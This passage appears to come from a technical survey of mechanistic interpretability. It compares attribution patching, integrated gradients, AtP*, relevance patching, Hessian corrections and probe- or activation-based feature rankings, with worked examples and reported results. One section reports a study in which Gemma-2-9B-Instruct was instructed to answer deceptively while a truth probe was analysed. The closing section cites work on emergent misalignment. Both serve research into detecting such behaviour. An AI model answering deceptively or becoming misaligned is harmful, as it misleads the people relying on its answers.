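In the worked example, the metric is $M(z) = z - 0.1z^2$. A feature with an activation of 5 gets an attribution of zero because the slope there is zero, but ablating it changes the metric by −2.5.

Derivatives can recover the exact answer in two ways. One is to average the slope along the path from 5 to 0. The slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5:

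$$(0 - 5) \times 0.5 = -2.5$$

The other is to stay at $z = 5$ and add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which uses the rate at which the slope itself changes. Here that rate is −0.2 everywhere:

$$(0 - 5) \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (0 - 5)^2 \times (-0.2) = -2.5$$

An estimate with a second-order term is exact only if the slope changes at a constant rate, as it does for a parabola. In a transformer, that rate changes as the edit grows, so the estimate still has some error.

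### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from the earlier one. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If one token's score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and is *saturated*, meaning that a small change in the score barely changes the weight. A large change can still move attention to other tokens.

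Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures that key's score relative to the others. Suppose a patch lowers $s$ from 6 to 0, which reduces the attention weight from 0.998 to 0.5. The table compares several estimates of this change and of the change in the parabola above.

| Estimate | Parabola, $z$ from 5 to 0 | Attention weight, $s$ from 6 to 0 |
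|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0 | −0.015 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | −2.5 | −0.059 |
| The same, in five smaller steps | −2.5 | −0.488 |
| Average of ten gradients | −2.5 | −0.498 |
| Exact change | −2.5 | −0.498 |

The second-order term hardly helps with the attention weight, because at $s = 6$ the curve is nearly straight as well as nearly flat. The multi-step estimates do well because some of their points fall on the steep part of the curve. (The ten gradients here sit at the midpoints of ten equal segments. The spacing that Marks and colleagues used would give −2.75 for the parabola.)

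### Cancellation, large edits and flat metrics

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose that patching a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so the exact effect is +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation, which self-repair also creates, can make an estimate far too small even when each part is nearly right.

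Large edits cause errors even without saturation or cancellation, as in the parabola, and strong steering is an extreme case.

The gradient estimate also fails for some metrics. The KL divergence between the edited and unedited outputs has its minimum, zero, when there is no edit, so its gradient at the unedited activation is zero and so is every attribution. The second-order term is nonzero there, as is the gradient further along the path.

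### Early evidence

Syed, Rager and Conmy found the weak match reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, an $R^2$ of 0.27, on the *edges* (connections between components) of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The line of best fit between estimated and exact effects had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, and an $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52. The estimates and exact effects must therefore have had almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects scatter.

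For the edges with the worst overestimates, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved gradually from its original value to its patched value. Extrapolating from the initial slope therefore overestimated the total change.

Even so, ranking edges by attribution recovered circuits well. On two of three tasks, it matched the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges exactly. Good recovery only requires that edges inside the circuit score higher than edges outside it, which can happen even when individual estimates are far off. The circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard.

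### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the averaging method that Marks and colleagues used, approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, provided that only one component changes. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a curve's slopes gives its total change.

Integrated gradients takes a lot of compute when components are moved one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so computing the gradient at ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly requires only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, which is less compute, so the one-at-a-time method is useful mainly as a benchmark.

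The practical version moves many components together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a version for edges, called EAP-IG. With ten points, it needs about ten forward and backward passes per prompt, regardless of how many edges the model has. But moving components together changes what the method estimates whenever they interact.

Suppose features A and B have activations $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and we ablate them to zero. The metric could be $ab$ if the behaviour requires both features, or $a + b - ab$ if either is enough.

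| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of ablating A alone | −1 | 0 |
| Single gradient for A | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for A, moving A and B together | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exact effect of ablating both | −1 | −1 |

The joint path splits the combined effect equally between the features. It estimates the effect of ablating A alone less accurately than a single gradient does in both columns. The same applies to SAE features when all features in a layer move together.

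### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, makes two changes to attribution patching. For saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. If $a$ is the list of a head's attention weights and $a^{\mathrm{patch}}$ is the list after patching a query, the estimate is

$$(a^{\mathrm{patch}} - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

In the sigmoid example, this correction would give the exact change in the weight, −0.498. The correction for a key works the same way, but is summed over all the queries that attend to it. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. The correction doesn't transfer directly to SAE features in the residual stream, because each feature can change the queries and keys of every later head at once.

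For cancellation, AtP* uses a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect exposes the direct one. With $L$ layers and $\hat I_\ell$ as the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell|$$

If the neuron from the earlier example is in a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that reacts gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.1. The score is $12.2/23 = 0.53$, which is about five times the plain estimate but still below the true effect of 1. Like any score built from absolute values, it loses the effect's sign.

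Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt about cities and countries, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain attribution patching had underrated most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

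GradDrop matters less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. In that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They evaluated how the methods rank components, not the sizes of the estimates. To check for missed components, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and use a statistical test to set an upper limit on the largest effect among them.

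### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but change the backward pass. In place of the gradient $g$ they use a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions:

$$(f_i^{\mathrm{patch}} - f_i)\,(d_i \cdot \rho)$$

The backward pass computes $\rho$ with special rules for the nonlinear parts of the model:

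| Part of the model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | hold the rescaling factor constant |
| Activation function $x\,\Phi(x)$ | hold $\Phi(x)$ constant |
| Attention | hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two signals that depend on the same input | count half the usual gradient |

Nanda had already recommended holding the rescaling factor constant. A patched activation usually has about the same length as the original, so the factor barely changes, but the gradient can predict a large change.

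The rule for activation functions works well when the new value is zero. If we write the worked example as $M(z) = z\,(1 - 0.1z)$ and hold the bracket constant, the coefficient at $z = 5$ is 0.5 instead of 0, and the estimate for ablation is −2.5, which is exact. Patching the feature to 3 instead changes the metric by −0.4, but the rule gives −1.0. The rule assumes that the metric stays proportional to the feature, which holds here at zero and at the starting value but not in between.

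Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of two-name prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains from relevance patching were large for MLP outputs and the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. One reason may be that the attention rule holds the attention weights constant, so a component that matters only because it changes where later heads attend gets a score of zero.

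The researchers also used relevance patching to find circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, but finding them took only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. This comparison does not show that relevance patching estimates the effects of individual features more accurately, because it evaluates whole circuits. The large gains in correlation do not show this either, because they are for whole layers' outputs, where a single gradient is least accurate. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

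### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the second-order term. For an edit that adds a vector $\delta$ to the activation, the corrected estimate is

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The *Hessian* $H$ is a table with the second derivative of the metric for every pair of coordinates. It would have four million entries for a single activation vector with 2,000 coordinates, but the method never computes the full table:

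1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get $g$, and keep the record of how the software calculated it.
2. Compute the single number $g \cdot \delta$ and run a second backward pass from it, which gives the vector $H\delta$.
3. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ and halve it.

Zhang and Wang found that this took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. For an SAE feature, $\delta$ is $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$.

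A simpler correction would use only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. Most of the gradient estimate's error therefore comes from how later parts of the network respond to the edit.

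When the edit is large, the second-order term can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the edit into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient $g_k$ and Hessian $H_k$ at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, g_k \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^{\top} H_k\, \delta \right]$$

For a smooth enough metric, the limit on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

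Zhang and Wang's main measure looks at the five components with the largest exact effects. It is the average absolute error of their estimates, divided by the range of the exact effects. The results for attention heads include:

| Model and prompts | Single gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
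| GPT-2, two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

In Pythia, using one step more than doubled the error because the edit was too large for a second-order approximation. Using five steps reduced the error to only slightly below that of the single gradient.

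Curvature does not seem to explain all the remaining error. One-at-a-time integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but in the Pythia case the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. On the factual prompts, every method left an error above 30% in every model. Possible causes include abrupt changes in the metric between points, rounding errors, and small differences in how the software applies the edits.

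Computing the correction separately for each head takes two backward passes per head, more than the one forward pass needed to patch the head exactly. The method therefore saves compute only if the same passes are used for every component. Zhang and Wang's appendix describes combining all the edits into one $\delta$, computing $H\delta$ once and reading off each component's part. But each part then includes interactions with every other edit. In the example where both features are needed, this changes the correct estimate of −1 to −0.5, the value integrated gradients gives when the features move together. The paper's error bounds are for separately computed corrections. If interactions between edits are weak, the combined and separate corrections will be close.

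The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models, compared with the 25 GPU-days mentioned above, but integrated gradients also becomes feasible on those models if all the components move together. On smaller models, where both methods used ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction did better than integrated gradients on two of nine tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant on the other seven.

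### Which estimates to correct

To identify estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}$$

In the worked example, ablation from $z = 1$ has an attribution of −0.8 and a second-order term of −0.1, so $\tilde R$ is 0.125. From $z = 3$, the terms are −1.2 and −0.9, so $\tilde R$ is 0.75. From $z = 5$, the attribution is zero, so the score is infinite by convention. The saturated attention weight has a score of about 3, which correctly flags it even though a one-step correction would barely improve the estimate.

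On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. On GPT-2, correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

However, the second-order term in the numerator is the correction itself. A researcher who has calculated $\tilde R$ for every component can correct all of them with no further runs of the model. The score saves compute when the next stage is more expensive, as with a five-step correction or exact patching. (Guided-AP takes another route and uses a few exact measurements to correct the other estimates.)

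In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher testing only the top 20 exactly would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, high enough to be included in that test. Overall agreement with the exact ranking hardly changed (Kendall's tau was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after).

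### How large the errors are for SAE features

Zhang and Wang's main results are about heads and neurons, but they also test SAE features in an appendix. They used two SAEs for GPT-2 Small, 50 two-name prompts, and about 2,500 features per layer whose exact effects were not negligible.

| Layer | Correlation of single gradient with exact effects | Mean error, single gradient | Mean error, corrected |
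|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 |
| 9 | 0.9996 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 |

The correction removed 81–86% of the error, but the error was already very small. This fits Nanda's argument that the estimate works better when an edit changes only a small part of the stream. The results for neurons are also consistent with this. In Pythia-410M, estimates for editing a neuron after its activation function were typically off by about 4%, and the correction barely improved them. Estimates for editing a neuron before its activation function were typically off by 35%. An SAE feature's activation is also measured after its ReLU, and the feature's contribution to the stream is proportional to that activation.

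These correlations are much higher than the 0.81 that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Part of the difference may be that they removed each feature completely, whereas patching between two similar prompts may move a feature only slightly. GPT-2 Small is also a much smaller model, and all the prompts had the same form. A few features with large effects can produce a high correlation even if the estimates for the others are poor, and the mean error may hide large errors in a few important features.

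The estimates are likely to be worse when the metric is the activation of another SAE feature in a later layer. If that later feature is inactive, its ReLU has zero gradient, so an earlier feature gets an attribution of zero even if changing it would activate the later one.

### Accurate effects and faithful circuits

More accurate estimates often produce more faithful circuits, meaning circuits that keep the model's behaviour when the researcher replaces everything outside them. This does not always happen, because an estimate predicts the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model stays intact, and building a circuit changes many components at once.

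In the earlier example, either of the two features is enough to produce the behaviour, so the exact effect of ablating one alone is zero. A circuit chosen by exact single-feature effects would leave out both features and lose the behaviour. Integrated gradients on the joint path gives each feature a score of −0.5, which is wrong as an estimate of the effect of ablating one feature but leads to a better circuit.

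Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than circuits found with a single gradient on many tasks. In some cases, circuits chosen by exact patching were better than both. They also argue that measuring a circuit's overlap with a known circuit can't replace testing its faithfulness.

Zhang and Wang compared their correction with GIM, a method that modifies the backward pass through the attention softmax and is designed to find faithful circuits. On the five most important heads, GIM's estimates were significantly less accurate than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But in a separate test over the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so a method can improve most estimates while worsening those for the most important heads.

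They also built circuits from their own estimates. With corrections computed separately for each edge, the five-step version produced circuits that recovered more performance and matched the full model more closely than those from a single gradient or EAP-IG in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was the two-name task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG recovered the most performance and a single gradient gave the closest match.

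The choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani scored the same components with EAP-IG and relevance patching and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Under both methods, ablating the circuit usually harmed the model more than ablating random components of the same kinds. A successful ablation test therefore doesn't show that the circuit is the only reasonable one, or that the scores used to find it are accurate.

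### Ranking components without contrasting prompts

All these corrections start from an edit, and activation patching takes the edit from a contrasting prompt. The choice of that prompt affects which components look important. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid the contrast by looking for what stays the same across paraphrases. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, works as follows:

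1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples of a task.
2. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for every paraphrase, and average the five gradients for each example.
3. Within each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its size, and multiply by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

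The rankings were tested by patching the top heads in groups. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the method roughly matched or outperformed attribution patching and EAP-IG, and on four of them it did better within the top ten heads. On the two-name task, all of its top ten heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand. Rankings based only on the gradients' size or on the consistency of their direction did worse, which suggests that the directions shared across examples carry useful information.

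The scores don't estimate what an intervention would do. They are never negative, so they can't separate components that support the answer from those that oppose it. The group tests show only that the top of the ranking contains useful heads. The method also ranks parts of the model by their weights. An SAE feature isn't one of those parts, so ranking features would require modifying the method.

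## Rankings from activations and probes

Many studies rank features by how active they are or by how closely their activity follows a behaviour. These rankings need only recorded activations, which take one forward pass per prompt, whereas attribution also needs a backward pass and a differentiable metric.

### The scores and their cost

In the table, $f_i$ is feature $i$'s activation at one token and $y$ is an outcome, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The signs $+$ and $-$ mark prompts with and without the behaviour.

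| Score | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Peak activation | $\max f_i$ | at least one token activates the feature strongly |
| Mean activation | $\bar f_i$ | the feature is active often, strongly or both |
| Frequency | $p_i = P(f_i > 0)$ | the feature is active on many tokens |
| Mean difference | $\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-}$ | the feature is more active when the behaviour is present |
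| Frequency difference | $p_i^{+} - p_i^{-}$ | the feature is active more often when the behaviour is present |
| Correlation | $\mathrm{cov}(f_i, y) / (\sigma_{f_i} \sigma_y)$ | the activation and the outcome rise together |
| Probe alignment | $w \cdot d_i$ | the feature's direction raises the output of a probe with weights $w$ |

Some methods use mutual information instead of correlation. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the behaviour, so it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

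Peak, mean and frequency describe how a feature responds to input. The mean is the frequency times the average activation when active, so a feature that is active on 1% of tokens with an average activation of 50 has the same mean as one that is active on half of tokens with an average activation of 1. The two difference scores link a feature to a behaviour, but they are zero for any feature that is equally active on both sets of prompts, even if the model's behaviour depends on it.

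These scores can rule out features that are never active on the prompts, since ablating them to zero changes nothing. Activity alone is a much weaker guide to the importance of the remaining features. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Noël found that frequency no longer predicted effects after accounting for edit size.

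*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features active on more than 0.01% of tokens rose from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number with an attribution above a fixed threshold rose only from 328 to 1,427. Being active that often was therefore weaker evidence that a feature matters in the larger dictionaries. The second count relies on attributions, which in the study's checks correlated at 0.84 with exact patching effects but only at 0.36 with the effects of ablation to zero.

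Probe alignment comes from a linear probe, which predicts the outcome as $w \cdot x$ plus a constant. Since the activation $x$ is a sum of features, the prediction splits into one contribution per feature:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{terms for the bias and the error}$$

Apart from its sign, the attribution for ablation has the same form, $f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. The gradient $g$ comes from the model's later layers, whereas $w$ comes from a regression on recorded data.

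Computing the feature activations adds little computation to the forward pass. For a dictionary of 131,072 features and a stream of 3,584 dimensions, the encoder needs about 470 million multiplications per token, or 5% of the 9 billion that a 9-billion-parameter model needs. Attributions take the equivalent of about three forward passes per prompt, so recording only activations cuts the computation by at most a factor of about three. Researchers can also correlate recorded activations with a new outcome without running the model again, whereas attributions for a new metric need new backward passes.

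### How far a probe's prediction is from the attribution

Guo and colleagues proved that recorded activations don't, in general, determine intervention effects. They then measured the size of the problem in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks covered facts (capitals in two formats, languages, birthplaces and occupations), words (antonyms and last letters), patterns in the prompt (few-shot examples and two-name sentences), and addition and subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, then computed all gradients and ran all interventions on 1,755 others.

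The outcome $y$ was the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations for that task. For each feature, a probe read the activation at the prompt's last token along the feature's decoder direction. Its coefficient is the slope of the outcome on that reading:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(d_i \cdot x,\; y)}{\mathrm{var}(d_i \cdot x)}$$

The attribution for steering by one unit in the same direction is the average of $d_i \cdot g$. Both numbers predict the change in outcome per unit of movement, so they should be equal if the probe predicts the intervention's effect.

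Guo and colleagues computed both within groups of prompts that shared an answer and a length. Without this grouping, a probe would mostly measure differences between answers. A median of 63–82% of the ungrouped coefficient came from differences between groups.

Most of the tests used features chosen by FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature helps predict the outcome while allowing for correlations between features. These tests covered 756 combinations of feature and task. The attribution was a median 2.8–4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model, and was below 10% for about three quarters or more of the combinations.

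In a second test, Guo and colleagues took the ten features per task with the largest probe coefficients and steered the model slightly with each one. The attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. The probe coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the coefficients are noisy. To check whether noise could explain the gap, Guo and colleagues simulated probes whose true coefficients equalled the attributions. For the FDFI features, the median ratio in these simulations was 7–23%, well above the observed values. Noise makes the signs harder to interpret. The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs in 22–36% of cases, but noise alone would have produced a higher percentage. Among the 141 cases where both numbers were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

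### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues show that the probe's prediction minus the attribution splits exactly into three parts.

The probe's slope and the attribution can differ widely if the outcome is a curved function of the activation. The probe fits one straight line across prompts, while the attribution averages the slopes at the individual prompts.

*Omitted variables distort the probe's estimates.* As in the two-coordinate example, the estimated effect of one feature also contains the effects of everything that rises and falls with it, including activations at other tokens.

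The covariance between edit and sensitivity is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt. It need not be zero for ablation, which removes more where the feature is more active. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 on one prompt, and an activation of 0 and a slope of −0.5 on another. The attributions for ablation are −2 and 0, which average −1, although the average slope is zero and would suggest no average effect.

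Omitted variables cause the clearest failures. For example, in the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature may be active only on "Turkey", while the probe reads the activation at "speak". Ablating the feature doesn't change that reading, so the probe predicts no effect. But later attention layers can carry information from "Turkey" to "speak", so the ablation may still change the answer. Of the 548 cases where ablation had a non-negligible attribution, 213 involved a feature that was never active at the last token.

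Averaging the probe's reading over all tokens almost eliminates these zero predictions but doesn't make the predictions accurate. For probes of this kind, the attribution was typically only 6–30% of the predicted change.

The coefficient also depends on the other variables in the regression. When Guo and colleagues added readings from other tokens, a feature's coefficient changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, although the effect of the intervention was the same.

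### Predicting real interventions

The next test compared both kinds of prediction with the measured effects of ablating one feature at a time. The attributions used each prompt's own gradient.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with measured effect, gradient | Correlation with measured effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
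| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Guo and colleagues score sign predictions only for ablations that had some effect, and they count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes do worse than the 50% expected from random guessing mostly because they predict zero for features that are inactive at the last token. In the two Gemma models, the gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect much more reliably than its size.

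The attribution is less accurate for stronger steering. When Guo and colleagues moved the activation by each feature's maximum observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the FDFI features. At five times that distance, this rose to 65–74%, though the attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was in at least 95% of cases.

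This test may be lenient, because it used half the difference between the effects of steering forwards and backwards, which cancels some of the curvature. In the earlier example $M(z) = z - 0.1z^2$, the slope at $z = 1$ is 0.8. Raising $z$ by 1 adds 0.7 to the metric and lowering it by 1 subtracts 0.9. Half the difference between these changes is 0.8, which matches the slope even though neither step changes the metric by that amount.

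Guo and colleagues also checked how often the feature each score ranked first was the one with the strongest steering response. Across the 28 combinations of model and task, random choice would pick that feature about three times.

| Steering distance | Attribution | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

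Choosing a set of features is easier than picking the single best one. In the last experiment, each method chose up to ten features per task, and the researchers ablated the whole set on new prompts. Average effects, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, follow from the differences they report:

| Selection method | Average effect of ablating the set |
|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 |
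| FDFI | 0.58 |
| Mean difference | 0.35 |
| Rank test | 0.14 |
| Correlation | 0.12 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 |

The mean difference and the rank test here compare prompts with high and low values of the outcome. Attribution had an advantage because it chose sets to maximise the predicted total effect, and the experiment measured the total effect. Gemma-2-9B also contributes most of the average. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI did better than attribution and the mean difference did about equally well. Across tasks, the difference between attribution and FDFI was not statistically clear. FDFI uses only recorded activations and outcomes, so a good statistical method can choose influential sets without gradients.

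### A truth probe and the answers it predicts

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a probe reads also drive the model's behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

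They ranked the layer's 16,384 SAE features by absolute alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to each feature's activation. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped. They also measured how much the ablation changed the probe's output relative to its original value.

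| Set of 16 features | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The set in the first row came from a learned filter that reproduces the probe's output using few features. The filter accounts for both alignment and activation, as does the product $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. Ablating the set flipped nearly as many answers as removing the entire probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. The probe therefore contained useful information about behaviour, most of which was lost when the researchers ranked features by alignment alone.

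The weak result for the highest gradients doesn't count against attribution, because this ranking also ignores how active each feature is. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) likewise distinguish features that could cause an output, which a gradient finds, from those that did cause it, which attribution finds.

However, how active features are doesn't fully explain the effect of ablating them. Ablating the features with the highest probe alignment removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Both rankings also used absolute values, so they mixed features that push towards "True" with features that push towards "False". As Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the features high in both rankings, the share of flipped answers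 peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126.

The flips did not make the model more honest. In one run, 86 of 90 flips changed the answer from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one probe at one layer of one model, and its random controls are weak because most randomly chosen features are inactive at any given token. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features chosen only for probe alignment. This gap is smaller than in the main test.

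A probe's weights can also be arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed. The lists from the probes with no penalty and the strongest penalty had an overlap of 0.07 (features in both lists divided by features in either).

### Sets chosen by frequency that do affect behaviour

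Hoang and colleagues provide the best evidence for choosing features by activity. They studied tasks that Gemma-2-2B must solve from the prompt alone or from examples in it. The model had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, apply labels defined in the prompt, follow rules about fictional categories, or translate words after seeing examples.

The selection rule used only how often a feature was active at the last token before the answer. A feature had to be active on at least 90% of all examples, and on at least 90% of the examples in at least 90% of the prompt families (groups that share a template or set of demonstrations). This excludes features tied to one word or one prompt format. Between 4 and 78 features passed, depending on the task and the SAE.

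Hoang and colleagues ablated each set as a whole on examples the model answered correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. As controls, they ablated 20 sets of the same size, made up of other features with similar frequency and strength. The table gives accuracy after ablating the selected features, followed by the average for the controls.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
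| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labels | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Fictional rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

In all 12 settings, ablating the selected features lowered accuracy more than ablating the controls did. In one setting, removing nine features cut accuracy to 18.4%. The controls were less consistently active than the selected features, because the rule had already taken every feature that was consistent enough to pass. This mismatch could explain some of the difference in accuracy, but it is unlikely to account for the largest gaps.

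The same features had much less predictable effects individually. Hoang and colleagues ablated each of the 239 selected features separately in many contexts and compared the changes to the logits. Only three features changed the logits in a consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for. Inconsistent effects make sense for a feature that helps with copying, because it must raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its frequency can show that it takes part in the task, but not which answer's logit it will raise.

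These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. Hoang and colleagues removed whole sets of features at once, so an important set could include some irrelevant features, and features that can replace one another were often removed together. They also measured accuracy, which falls no matter which wrong answer the model gives. Predicting the sign and size of one feature's effect is a much harder test.

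### When an activation score is enough

A first filter has to keep enough of the important features for later tests to find them, even if its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, for example, ranks features by how much their activation changed after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steers with 1,000 of those whose activation fell most. Such shortlists can include many features with little or no effect. All 300 features that Khan and colleagues chose contrastively in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affected the output, but in other settings as few as 75 of the 300 did.

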